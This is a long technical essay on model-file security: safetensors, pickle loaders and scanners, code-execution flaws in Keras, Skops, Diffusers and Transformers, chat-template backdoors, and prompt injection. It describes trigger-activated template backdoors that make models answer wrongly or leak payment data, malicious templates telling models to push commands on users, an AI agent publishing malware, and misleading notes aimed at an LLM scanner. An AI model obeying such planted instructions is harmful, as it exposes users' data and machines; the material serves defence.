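On 8 April 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, a group of open-source AI projects within the Linux Foundation. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and code repository, while Hugging Face's two main developers still run the project day to day. The format didn't change, so existing files still work. The main effect is that no single company controls a format that many now depend on.

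Hugging Face says safetensors is the default format on its Hub and that tens of thousands of models use it. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) quotes a foundation executive calling it a de facto standard for sharing models. Both claims come from the format's past and present owners, but *CryptoTensors* (2025), an independent proposal for encrypting model files, also reports that many leading models come in the safetensors format by default.

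The developers plan to load tensors directly onto GPUs and other AI chips, and to formally support more of the compact number types that make models smaller. These types have already complicated the loader. Three four-bit numbers take up one and a half bytes, so the loader needs an extra rule to reject any tensor that ends halfway through a byte. Each new feature like this adds code that has to be correct.

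EleutherAI's 2023 announcement promised a version 1.0 "in the near future", but the newest release in CERN's package index is 0.8.0. Snyk's *safetensors* entry in its commercial vulnerability database lists no known security problems in the Python package, but it doesn't cover software others have written to read the format.

PyTorch has long used pickle to save models. Its developers and the safetensors team are now working on using safetensors in PyTorch's core, but the April announcement said only that this "may" happen and gave no date.

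## Sharing a complete model without letting code back in

The example file in the last section held one tensor, w, with two rows of three numbers. The file doesn't specify whether a program should multiply its input by w, add w to something or use it as a lookup table. To let visitors try a model, the model site therefore needs the model's architecture and settings, such as the number of layers, as well as its weights. For a language model, it also needs a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Any of these additions can bring back the code that safetensors keeps out of the weights file.

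### Four ways to supply the architecture

| Approach | Example | What the model's author controls | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights plus code the user already has | Safetensors with a standard library | The numbers, and a choice among built-in architectures | A new architecture doesn't work until someone adds it to the library |
| A fixed set of operators | ONNX | How operations from a published list fit together | Many models can't be converted |
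| JSON that names Python objects | Keras, Skops | Any object that the loader's checks let through | Safety depends on those checks |
| Code downloaded with the model | Repositories with their own Python files | Anything the user's account can do | The user has to trust the author |

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared such options across five popular AI libraries and five model-sharing hubs. The libraries' documentation describes 13 ways of saving a model, and six of them do nothing to stop a malicious file from running code. Five of those six use unrestricted pickle. Among the hubs, only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploads. PyTorch Hub will run Python code from any public GitHub repository without checking it.

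Saving only the weights is fairly safe if the architecture's code comes with a library the user already trusts, because the model's author has no influence over that code. But if the user copies the architecture's code from the stranger who supplied the weights, they still end up running the stranger's code.

XGBoost, a library that typically builds models from decision trees, avoids this problem because its models all have the same structure. Its JSON files need no architecture and hold no code. But XGBoost's documentation recommends pickle for also saving certain training settings.

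ONNX suits a wider range of models. An ONNX file describes a model as a network of standard operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and the program that loads the file supplies the code for each operation. The documentation of scikit-learn, another of the five libraries, calls ONNX the "most secure solution". But ONNX can't represent many scikit-learn models, and the format is much better for running a model than for training it further. Developers can also add operations through outside libraries, which then become part of the trusted base.

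### JSON that can name any function

A JSON file holds only text, numbers and a few other simple values, so people tend to regard it as harmless. Suppose a model's file includes this entry:

```
{"layer": "Dense", "size": 64}
```

A cautious loader looks up each layer's name in a short table of layer types. If the name is there, as "Dense" is, the loader creates a layer of that type. Otherwise, it rejects the name. But researchers often invent their own layers, so a more flexible loader might search all of Python for the name and call whatever it finds, using the other values in the entry. Pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions do the same thing, so the file would be as dangerous as a pickle.

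Keras and Skops, a format for scikit-learn models, both describe complete models in JSON and have checks to stop this. Keras has a "safe mode", on by default, which is meant to block Python code stored inside a layer. Skops refuses to load types it doesn't trust until the user has approved them. Digregorio and colleagues studied the source code of both and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a malicious file run code:

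| Library | Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | The loader accepted ordinary Python functions as layers | It accepts names only from a list of trusted modules |
| Keras | A file could use functions in the trusted modules to switch safe mode off | It accepts only certain kinds of Keras object and blocks some functions by name |
| Keras | Safe mode had no effect on an older file format, and users got no warning | Safe mode covers both formats |
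| Skops | The check covered an object's type but not what the file fetched from the object | The check covers both |
| Skops | The check and the loader used different parts of a function's name | The loader insists on the expected module |
| Skops | A tool for writing model descriptions could load a pickle without asking | The user has to allow pickle explicitly |

The second Keras flaw bypassed the fix for the first. Keras's developers had allowed files to use only modules they trusted, but those modules contained functions written without protection against a hostile caller. Two of the Skops flaws resemble the trick with repeated JSON names in the previous section, because the loader used something other than what the check had approved.

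Google's security team, which handles reports about Keras, marked the third flaw "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, a barrier that attackers should never be able to cross. The team argued that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible", because "models are code". It said it wasn't speaking for Keras's developers, who did fix the flaw.

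The team's position makes sense for a loader that can reach much of Python. Such a loader has to block every harmful combination of functions, and each repair to Keras had closed only the routes already known. The position applies less well to a file that contains only arrays. Digregorio and colleagues also warn against relying on file formats for security, but they focused on formats for complete models and left safetensors for future work.

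A library can still undo the protection of a safetensors file. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this problem in libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple. All three passed a model's settings to Hydra, a tool that creates Python objects by name. The libraries needed Hydra only to create objects of their own types, but it would call any function named in the settings. Salesforce's and Apple's libraries stored weights only as safetensors. Apple's could also read settings from the notes in the safetensors header, so a file could pass all six of the loader's checks and still make the library run an attacker's program.

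Hydra's developers responded with a list of forbidden functions. Unit 42 points out that attackers can easily evade it, because Python often has several names for the same function. NVIDIA's fix is stronger. Its library looks up the name and then checks the resulting object against a list of permitted ones, so using another name doesn't help. Unit 42 had found no attacks using these flaws by December 2025.

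### Files with a "Safe" label

Hugging Face runs several scanners on each upload and displays the most serious result. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a test file for each of their six flaws several weeks after the flaws became public. They did not try to disguise the files.

Hugging Face labelled three of the six "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The other file got no final label because one scanner didn't finish. Both "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported, so "not checked" would have been more accurate. Six files are too few to estimate a catch rate. Two harmless Keras models also got an "Unsafe" label because they contained a type of layer that can hold code.

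The researchers also asked 53 people with experience sharing models how comfortable they would feel running short programs that load a model. For Keras, the average score was 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. The number of people worried that a file might run code fell from 44 to 8. PyTorch has a similar option called `weights_only`, which raised the average from 5.9 to 7.0 and cut the number worried from 28 to 13.

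The people in the survey were right that safe mode is better than nothing, but many seem to have trusted it more than Google's security team did. The word "safe" may be partly responsible, but the difference between the two libraries could also have arisen because people were told that the PyTorch option required separate code for the architecture. The researchers recruited through social media and professional contacts, so the numbers may not apply to AI developers in general.

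Fixes also take time to reach users. After Keras released the version that fixed the first flaw, people still downloaded versions from 2023 more often than most newer ones.

### Code downloaded with the model

A researcher who invents a new kind of layer can't describe it in terms of existing ones, so the easiest way to share the model is to put the layer's Python code in the same repository as the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined about 45,000 repositories with such code across five hubs. Hugging Face alone had around 2.1 million models at the time, so most models don't need custom code.

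Hugging Face's libraries don't run this code unless the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. The code can then do anything the user's account can, including reading passwords and deleting files. The user could read the code first, but it may be long, and its author can change it later unless the user specifies a fixed version.

The format of the weights makes no difference to this kind of attack. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case from 24 November 2026 that the security company JFrog discovered. An AI agent published a supposed language model whose files were a program for stealing passwords and keys. The agent tested the program on its own machine, which exposed its own keys. Hours later the same account published another supposed model that had no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled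 all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

In 2026 researchers also found several ways to run code without the user's permission. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio models, gets about 7 million downloads a month. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, explain that it checked for permission while downloading a model, but a different part of the library loaded the code later. Attackers could exploit this separation in several ways:

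- The two parts used different rules to recognise custom code. A file with a certain unusual name passed the check, and the library then ran it.
- The library fetched the settings first and the other files about 0.3 seconds later. An attacker could add malicious code to a repository in between and then remove it again.
- If the user already had a copy of the model on their own computer, the library skipped the download step and therefore the check.

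An attacker with a 0.3-second window would rarely catch a particular person's download. But if a model had 100,000 new downloads a day, spread evenly, the attacker would catch about one download in every three attempts.

Hugging Face repaired these flaws in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the place where the library loads code. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists the check's original position as the root cause of three related flaws. The repair follows the same principle as Google's SafeDB, since anything that performs the risky operation now has to go through the check.

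Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models, had a similar problem. According to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, one entry in a model's settings file could make the library run an attacker's code even if the user had refused permission. The flaw was in released versions for about six months. It affected only people who had installed an optional package, but Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, says this package is common on machines with GPUs. A less serious flaw followed in September. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) reports that the library saved a repository's code on the user's computer before asking for permission, though it still asked before running the code.

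An option like `trust_remote_code` leaves the risky operation in the library, so every path to it needs a correct check. The model site could instead use a loader that cannot import code from a repository and supports only built-in architectures. People with new architectures would have to wait for the site's programmers to review and add their code.

### Chat templates

A language model reads a conversation as text with special markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. Different models learn different markers during training, so each comes with its own chat template to insert them. Most templates are programs written in Jinja2, which has the loops, conditions and text editing they need for tasks such as describing the tools a model can use. A GGUF file usually contains the template as well as the weights, while a safetensors model has it in a separate file.

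In 2024 a researcher showed that a malicious template could run Python code in one popular program for GGUF models. The developers fixed this by running templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment where a template can do little except produce text. A template can still do harm from inside the sandbox, because the text goes to a language model, which may follow instructions in it.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, used this to build a backdoor without changing a model's weights. Let m be a conversation, T(m) the text that the original template makes from it, and h a hidden instruction from the attacker. The altered template T′ works like this:

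- T′(m) = h followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase
- T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

When the trigger appears in a conversation, the template puts the hidden instruction at the top of the text the model receives, where the operator's instructions normally go. Otherwise the model receives the same text as before, so testing it on ordinary conversations can't reveal the backdoor. The attacker can choose a common phrase as the trigger and doesn't have to be present when someone types it. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

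Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. One model, for example, said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. Using the trigger phrase with the original template, or the altered template without the phrase, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average.

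Another hidden instruction told the models to include the attacker's web address in their answers. They did so about 90% of the time when told to make the address visible, 81% when told to hide it in the page's code and 67% when told to encode it. They never included it without the trigger. The attack worked about equally well in four different programs for running models.

An AI agent can do more damage than a model that only writes text, because it can also use tools. Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 trials on two standard sets of agent tasks. On one set, agents carried out the attacker's instruction in 61% of triggered trials when running on Mistral-8B, 69% on GPT-OSS-20B and 19% on Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was never above 0.8%. Qwen3-8B's rate seems to have been lower because the model often ran out of space for its reasoning or kept to the user's task, rather than because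 of caution. In a separate test, a shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the attacker in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase as normal.

Most of the defences tested had almost no effect. These defences look for hostile instructions in the web pages and documents that an agent reads, but the template adds its instruction before the agent reads anything. One defence cut the success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36% on the second set of tasks, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate work.

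The models in these experiments were small compared with the best ones available in late 2026, which might be less likely to follow an odd instruction. But the hidden instruction appears where a model is supposed to follow what it reads, so a model that follows instructions more faithfully could be easier to attack. Fogel and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on such models, though they say this doesn't prove that one causes the other.

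They also uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, whose scanners found nothing wrong. When the paper appeared, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a popular program for running models, had committed to a fix.

### Five malicious models in November 2026

Criminals were using the method by November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan for the security project Malspark that covered all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November.

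ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that a new account, Mir2k, created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and had the names of models that people were expecting. The other two offered "uncensored" versions of language models and account for 1,946 of the downloads. Each file had a Windows program hidden after the last tensor. Software for running GGUF models reads only the parts of the file listed in its header, so it ignored the extra bytes and the models worked normally.

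The chat templates were clean at first. On 26 November the attacker replaced them with versions containing an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run. Loading the model did not start the program hidden in its file, but running the command extracted the program and started it. The program could steal saved passwords, record the keyboard and webcam, and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency.

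The second account, timdedid, published three identical models that targeted AI agents. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attack would work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. The title of Düzgün's report refers to victims, but the 2,428 downloads may include several by the same person, and many people who downloaded a model may never have run the command. The scan could also have missed malicious models that work differently. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), but an identical copy of one model was still available from Ollama,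 another service for sharing models. People who had already downloaded the files still had them.

Safetensors would have blocked half of the Mir2k attack. Its loader rejects a file with bytes after the last tensor, so the attacker couldn't have hidden the program there. An attacker could still store a program inside a tensor listed in the header, as the last section explained, or have the command download it from the internet. Safetensors would not have blocked the other half, because the chat template is in a separate file and works the same way whatever format the weights are in.

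### Approving templates in advance

Templates are at least easier to inspect than weights, because they are readable text. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing a downloaded template with the original publisher's version, which would reveal any added lines. But many companies change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own safety instructions, and the comparison would flag those changes too. A scanner could look for typical signs of a backdoor, but an attacker could disguise them.

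A hub could instead keep a list of approved templates and reject all others by default. In April 2026 Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but they contained only 3,130 different templates. At ten minutes each, an expert would need about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks, to review them all. The hub would also have to check every later change to a repository, because Mir2k's templates were harmless for the first few days.

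The model site has an easier job because it supports a limited number of architectures. It can ignore uploaded templates and use its own copy of the publisher's template for each model. Anyone who trained a model to use a new kind of tool would then have to ask the site to add a template.

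## Handling files that still arrive in unsafe formats

The model site can require safetensors for new uploads, but some models that its users want exist only as pickles. A newspaper that receives leaked documents has a similar problem, since it can hardly ask an anonymous source to send a spreadsheet again in a safer format. There are five main ways to handle such a file, here roughly from strongest to weakest:

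| Choice | When it fits | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the format | Senders can easily supply another one | People complain, or send the file some other way |
| Load only a restricted subset | Most files need only a few features | Harmless files cause errors, but a hole in the loader may go unnoticed |
| Rebuild the file in a safe format | People need the content, not the original | Links, formulas or other features go missing |
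| Open it in isolation | Someone needs everything in the file | Work is slow and awkward, but an escape may leave no sign |
| Scan it | Nothing stronger is practical | False alarms are obvious, but missed attacks aren't |

These choices often work best together. For example, a program that rebuilds a file has to read the original first, so it should do this in isolation.

People quickly notice when a defence blocks a harmless file, and they often respond by switching the defence off.

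### Blocking macros from the internet

Microsoft Office used to open a document with its macros disabled and show a button to enable them. Attackers included instructions in their documents to click it. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and remove the button from the warning.

Office recognises these files by a label called the Mark of the Web, which browsers and e-mail programs attach when they save a file. The block therefore fails if a program drops the label before Office opens the file, because Office then treats the document as local. A user can also remove the label in the file's properties.

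The e-mail security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while their use of Windows shortcuts and container files, such as disk images and RAR archives, rose by nearly 175%. A shortcut can run a command when someone opens it, so it doesn't need a macro. Disk images were useful to attackers because Windows didn't pass the label that marks downloaded files on to the files inside, a gap that Microsoft closed in November 2022. Some attackers then turned to OneNote notebooks containing scripts, and Microsoft restricted those too.

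Proofpoint counted the campaigns it tracked, not victims, so its figures can't show whether people became safer overall. Microsoft was still introducing the block in June 2022, so much of the change came from attackers preparing for it. But attackers clearly considered macros less useful than before.

Microsoft had blocked macros in files from the internet, but attackers wanted any e-mail attachment that would start a program, and they could still use disk images and shortcuts for that. A company that accepts only a short list of attachment types would have blocked both before anyone thought of using them.

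### Rebuilding documents from permitted parts

A newspaper that receives a leaked spreadsheet needs its figures but not its macros. Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) extracts the permitted content from a file and writes it into a new one. Here, a CDR program might copy each cell's text, numbers and formatting into a new spreadsheet. It never copies the macros, so it doesn't have to detect whether they are malicious.

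This is safer than deleting the dangerous parts of the original. If a later version of Office adds a new way to run code, a deletion tool will miss it until someone updates the tool, while the CDR program will leave it out by default.

The protection depends on how thoroughly the CDR program rebuilds the content. If it copies an embedded picture byte for byte, a malformed picture can still exploit a bug in the reader's image decoder, as the WebP file did on the iPhone. It is safer for the program to decode the picture and save the pixels as a new image. The program also has to parse hostile files, so a bug in its parser could let an attacker take it over.

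Users may not notice when CDR removes something they needed. For example, it might replace a formula with a fixed number, so an accountant who changes one cell gets an outdated total. The newspaper could keep the original on an isolated computer in case a reporter needs to check it.

### Turning pages into pixels

The clearest example of reconstruction is a program that converts each page to a picture and makes a new document from the pictures. Dangerzone, a free program from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, does this for journalists and others who receive documents from strangers:

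1. It opens the document in a sandbox without network access.
2. Software in the sandbox draws each page and sends out its width, its height and the colours of its pixels.
3. A program outside the sandbox builds a new PDF from those pixels.

An A4 page at 150 dots per inch is about 1,240 pixels wide and 1,754 high. At three bytes per pixel, the program outside should receive exactly 1,240 × 1,754 × 3 = 6,524,880 bytes. It only has to check that the dimensions are reasonable and the byte count is correct. Any sequence of that many bytes is a valid picture, so the document's macros, scripts and malformed fonts cannot reach that program.

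If the document exploits a bug and takes over the software in the sandbox, the attacker can send out any pixels they like, including a page that differs from the original. But the program outside still treats the bytes only as colours. To do more, the attacker must also escape the sandbox or find a bug in the small program that receives the pixels.

The new PDF has no working links or formulas, and nobody can edit the text. Optical character recognition can make the text searchable again, with occasional mistakes. The PDF is fine for reading a leaked memo but useless for someone who has to keep working on a budget.

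### How many models still use pickle

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle. The repositories with pickles had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, over 400 million of them from repositories that offered models only as pickles.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickles in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The 45% found by Kellas and colleagues covered popular repositories of any age, so the two figures don't show a fall in pickle's share over time. But they suggest that most people who publish new models choose another format, while older pickles remain popular.

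Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that downloaded a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. Two of the supposed models were only 495 bytes long. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files when Rapid7 examined them.

### PyTorch's weights-only loader

Most pickled models need only a few of the functions that a pickle can call. PyTorch's `weights_only` option restricts the loader to the functions needed to rebuild tensors and some simple types, such as numbers and dictionaries. If a file names any other function, the loader stops with an error. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the loader also can't import new Python modules while it reads a file.

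The option was off by default for several versions, so it protected only people who knew about it. Version 2.6 turned it on by default. Programs that loaded a complete pickled model, including its architecture, then stopped working until someone changed them.

Kellas and colleagues checked how often the restriction would cause problems. They could analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that had only pickles. In 219 of these, or 15.4%, at least one file needed a function outside the permitted list. Together, those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month.

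When the loader rejects a file, its error message gives the user two ways to load it anyway, which are to add the missing function to the permitted list or to turn the restriction off. The message warns that turning the restriction off can let the file run code, and that people should do this only if they trust the source. But someone who has just downloaded a popular model may well turn it off because that is the quickest solution.

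The restricted loader has also had serious flaws. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one that let a file run commands even with `weights_only` on. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier and scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The researcher's report, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, notes that PyTorch's documentation had described this loading method as safe. The flaw involved TorchScript, a PyTorch format that can store a model as a program. PyTorch passed these files to a different loader, which the restriction didn't cover. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw before it became public, but users of older versions had to upgrade.

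OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) records another flaw, which PyTorch fixed in version 2.10. The restricted loader didn't properly check that a tensor's declared size matched the data in the file, so a malicious file could corrupt memory and possibly run code. Safetensors' loader also compares the two for every tensor, but its format is much simpler and this is one of only a handful of checks.

PyTorch's current manual page, *torch.load*, lists the restriction as the default but still warns users never to load data from an untrusted source. PyTorch says the restricted loader doesn't prevent denial-of-service attacks, such as a file that uses up all the memory, and that memory corruption might still be possible. For the model site, the restricted loader is much better than ordinary pickle, but it should run in isolation.

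### Deriving a policy from a library's source code

PyTorch has a single default list of allowed functions, so it can't include every function that specialised libraries need. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate list for each library by analysing its source code. The user has to know which library a model belongs to, but this is normally in the model's documentation.

Suppose a library has a type called Model, and each Model contains a Tensor. To rebuild a Tensor, the library calls its own function `read_weights_to_tensor` with a file name. PickleBall works out the policy like this:

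1. It starts with Model. This type has no special rebuilding function, so PickleBall lets files import Model and adds the types of its parts to a queue.
2. It takes Tensor from the queue. Tensor does have a rebuilding function, so PickleBall lets files import and call `read_weights_to_tensor`.
3. It looks at the function's argument, which is ordinary text. Nothing is left in the queue, so the analysis ends.

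A pickle for this library can therefore import two things and call one of them. If it names the function that runs operating-system commands, PickleBall blocks it.

Python makes this analysis difficult because a program can add new parts to an object while running. For example, a training program might attach notes about the training run that aren't in the library's definition of Model. If a file refers to something outside the policy, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. Many models never use the missing part, so they work normally.

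Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 that they classed as malicious. PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%) and gave the same results as ordinary pickle on test inputs. PyTorch's restricted loader loaded 157 (62.3%). Neither let any malicious file run its code.

Almost all of PickleBall's advantage came from four libraries, where it loaded 46 of 95 models and PyTorch's loader loaded none. PickleBall rejected most models from YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition systems, partly because their files refer to the same type by different names. The analysis takes about 14 seconds per library, but the researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries before their tool could read it properly.

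PickleBall's perfect score against 84 malicious files is limited evidence of its security, because none of the files was designed to evade it. Scanners had already found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to evade scanners. Qin and colleagues later concluded that one of the 84 was harmless.

An attacker could still try to misuse functions that the policy permits. In the example above, the attacker could choose the file name that a malicious file passes to `read_weights_to_tensor`. PickleBall's real policies typically let a file call about 61 functions, although most models in the test needed only two. Kellas and colleagues know of no attack that works by combining permitted functions, but they say it remains an open question whether one is possible.

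PickleBall's protection also depends on the library's source code being trustworthy. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) points out that if an attacker slips a malicious function into that code, PickleBall may add it to the policy as legitimate. However, a user with that library installed would already be in danger, whatever format the model used.

### SafePickle and DITTO

SafePickle and DITTO are meant to improve on scanners such as Hugging Face's import scan, which lists the functions a pickle imports and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* says the scan is "not 100% foolproof".

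A function's name often isn't enough to identify an attack. For example, Python's `getattr` fetches part of an object by name. Attackers can use it to reach a dangerous function, but many YOLO model files also call it to rebuild the model. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found all of them harmless. Another 2,998 of the 8,859 scanned files had a "caution" label. If a third of pickle files carry a warning, users will probably learn to ignore it.

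SafePickle examines the pickle's instructions instead of its function names. It calculates what share of the file each type of instruction makes up, and a machine-learning program trained on labelled examples uses those shares to classify the file as malicious or safe. This takes less than a thousandth of a second per file. But an attack may need only a few instructions, which would hardly change the proportions in a file with thousands of others. Ohayon and colleagues did not test SafePickle against attackers who manipulate the proportions, and leave that to future work.

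DITTO tries to work out what the file would do. It lets the real AI library unpack the file, then takes over just before the pickle would run. It steps through the pickle's instructions, recording each suspicious function call without making it. It then removes the routine steps and uses a language model to judge whether the rest looks like an attack.

Unpacking the file with the real library avoids a common weakness in scanners. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) explains that PyTorch opens ZIP archives with its own code, while scanners use Python's. An attacker can therefore make an archive that PyTorch opens but a scanner can't. Qin and colleagues tried seven files that exploited such differences, and three widely used scanners failed to examine any of them.

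They also discovered a new way for a malicious pickle to run commands without the name of the command-running function appearing as an import. A pickle can refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a table. The malicious file can first change the table so that a number leads to the command-running function, then use that number. One scanner, ModelScan, marked both of their test files as safe.

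| Tool and test | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted loader, on PickleBall's data | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall, on its own data | 0% | 20.2% |
| SafePickle, on its own data | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| SafePickle, on PickleBall's data | 7.0% | 39.2% |
| PickleScan, on DITTO's data | 0% | 28.7% |
| ModelScan, on DITTO's data | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| DITTO, on its own data | 0% | 0.7% |
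| DITTO with GPT-4.1-nano, on its own data | 26.1% | 0.3% |

The figures for PickleScan and ModelScan leave out files that the scanners couldn't open, which for ModelScan was about a fifth of the total.

SafePickle let through nearly 97% of the harmless files in its own collection but only 61% of those in PickleBall's. Even the result on its own collection is uncertain, because the percentages are consistent with a test that included only 16 malicious files.

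Ohayon and colleagues nevertheless say that SafePickle beats PickleBall on PickleBall's data, with an F1 score of 81.2 against 76.1. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number. For the collection's 82 malicious and 255 harmless files, the usual formula does give PickleBall 76, but it gives SafePickle only about 59 based on the error rates in the same table. PickleScan, an existing scanner, scored 86.8.

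DITTO's results are better, but they depend heavily on the language model. With its default model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged about 7 of 959 harmless ones. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small and fairly old model, it missed 24 attacks, mostly simple demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. In 7 of the 20 false alarms that the researchers examined, the default model's output explained why the file was harmless but still labeled it malicious.

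Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when most files are safe. Suppose people upload 100,000 pickles, of which 100 are malicious. At its measured rates, DITTO would catch all 100 and wrongly flag about 700 others, so one alarm in eight would be real. PickleScan would wrongly flag nearly 29,000. A small security team could review DITTO's 800 alarms, but probably not the about 29,000 from PickleScan.

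DITTO also gives attackers a new target, because the language model reads text from the file. Qin and colleagues hid an attack among more than 800 harmless steps and added a note claiming that the operations were part of PyTorch's normal start-up. DITTO still caught the attack, but they call the test preliminary, and a determined attacker could try many different notes.

### Converters that open the unsafe file

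Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes the danger for everyone who uses the new file, but someone has to open the pickle first. The early safetensors conversion tool put its own users at risk this way.

A shared conversion service is an even better target. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could take over Hugging Face's online converter with a malicious pickle. The converter used its own account to offer model owners safetensors versions of their models. An attacker could have used that trusted account to send altered models to many popular repositories.

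The model site can avoid this by converting models in much the same way as Dangerzone converts pages:

1. Start a new virtual machine with no network connection, passwords or other people's files.
2. Open the pickle there with PyTorch's restricted loader.
3. Write the tensors to a safetensors file and copy only that file out.
4. Check the file with the ordinary safetensors loader, then delete the virtual machine.

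If the pickle takes over the virtual machine, the attacker can choose the numbers in the new file. They gain little, because they could have put the same numbers in the original upload. About 85% of the pickle-only repositories in Kellas and colleagues' sample used only functions on the restricted loader's list. For the rest, the site could use PickleBall or ask the owner for a safetensors version.

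Conversion can change a model in small ways. PyTorch lets two tensors share memory, so changing one also changes the other. Safetensors files can't contain overlapping tensors, so a converter has to store separate copies or leave out one tensor and restore the sharing later. Conversion may also remove data that the owner didn't know was there. If someone takes the first five numbers of a 999-number tensor and saves them with PyTorch in the usual way, the file contains all 999, and a converter that copies only those five leaves out the rest.

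### Falling back to the old format

Many repositories keep the pickle file after converting a model to safetensors so that older software still works. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with both formats had about 1.7 billion downloads a month. Some newer language models store their weights in safetensors but also include a pickle file that records how they were trained.

If a program opens a pickle file whenever it can't load a safetensors file, an attacker can upload only a pickle, or add a safetensors file too damaged to load. The model then loads as usual, and the user may believe that safetensors protected them. Keras's safe mode had a similar gap with an older file format.

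A library can also turn off a protection for its users. Flair, a library for analysing text, needs functions that PyTorch's restricted loader doesn't permit, so its developers disabled the restriction in their own loading function. One Flair model has been downloaded more than a million times. People who load it get the unrestricted loader even if they have the latest version of PyTorch and never changed a setting.

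PyTorch has a setting that turns the restriction off wherever a program doesn't explicitly set it. An engineer might use it to load one old model and forget to change it back, leaving later downloads unprotected. Another setting, `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, forces the restriction on even when a library's code disables it. Flair's models would then fail with an error, which is inconvenient but easy to notice.

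The model site should use the forced setting in its converter and remove pickle support from the servers that run models. Its owners can test the removal by giving those servers a harmless pickled model with no safetensors file beside it. If the model loads, the servers still accept pickle files.

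## Building agents that hostile text cannot command

Even if the model site accepts only safetensors files, uses its own chat templates and removes its pickle loader, a stranger's text may still take control of what a model does. Suppose a visitor uses one of the site's models as an agent that can read and send e-mail, and asks it to summarize today's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. If the model follows it, the stranger gets the visitor's mail without exploiting any bug in the site's software. This attack is called prompt injection, a name the programmer Simon Willison gave it in 2022, after SQL injection.

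### Why a prompt has no placeholder

A database parses a command before it receives the placeholder's value, but a language model has no such step. The agent's software joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and any e-mail the agent reads into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model calculates the next token from all of them. Markers can show where the e-mail begins, and training can make the model give less weight to instructions after that point. But the model learns this only from examples, so it may still follow instructions in an e-mail unlike those examples.

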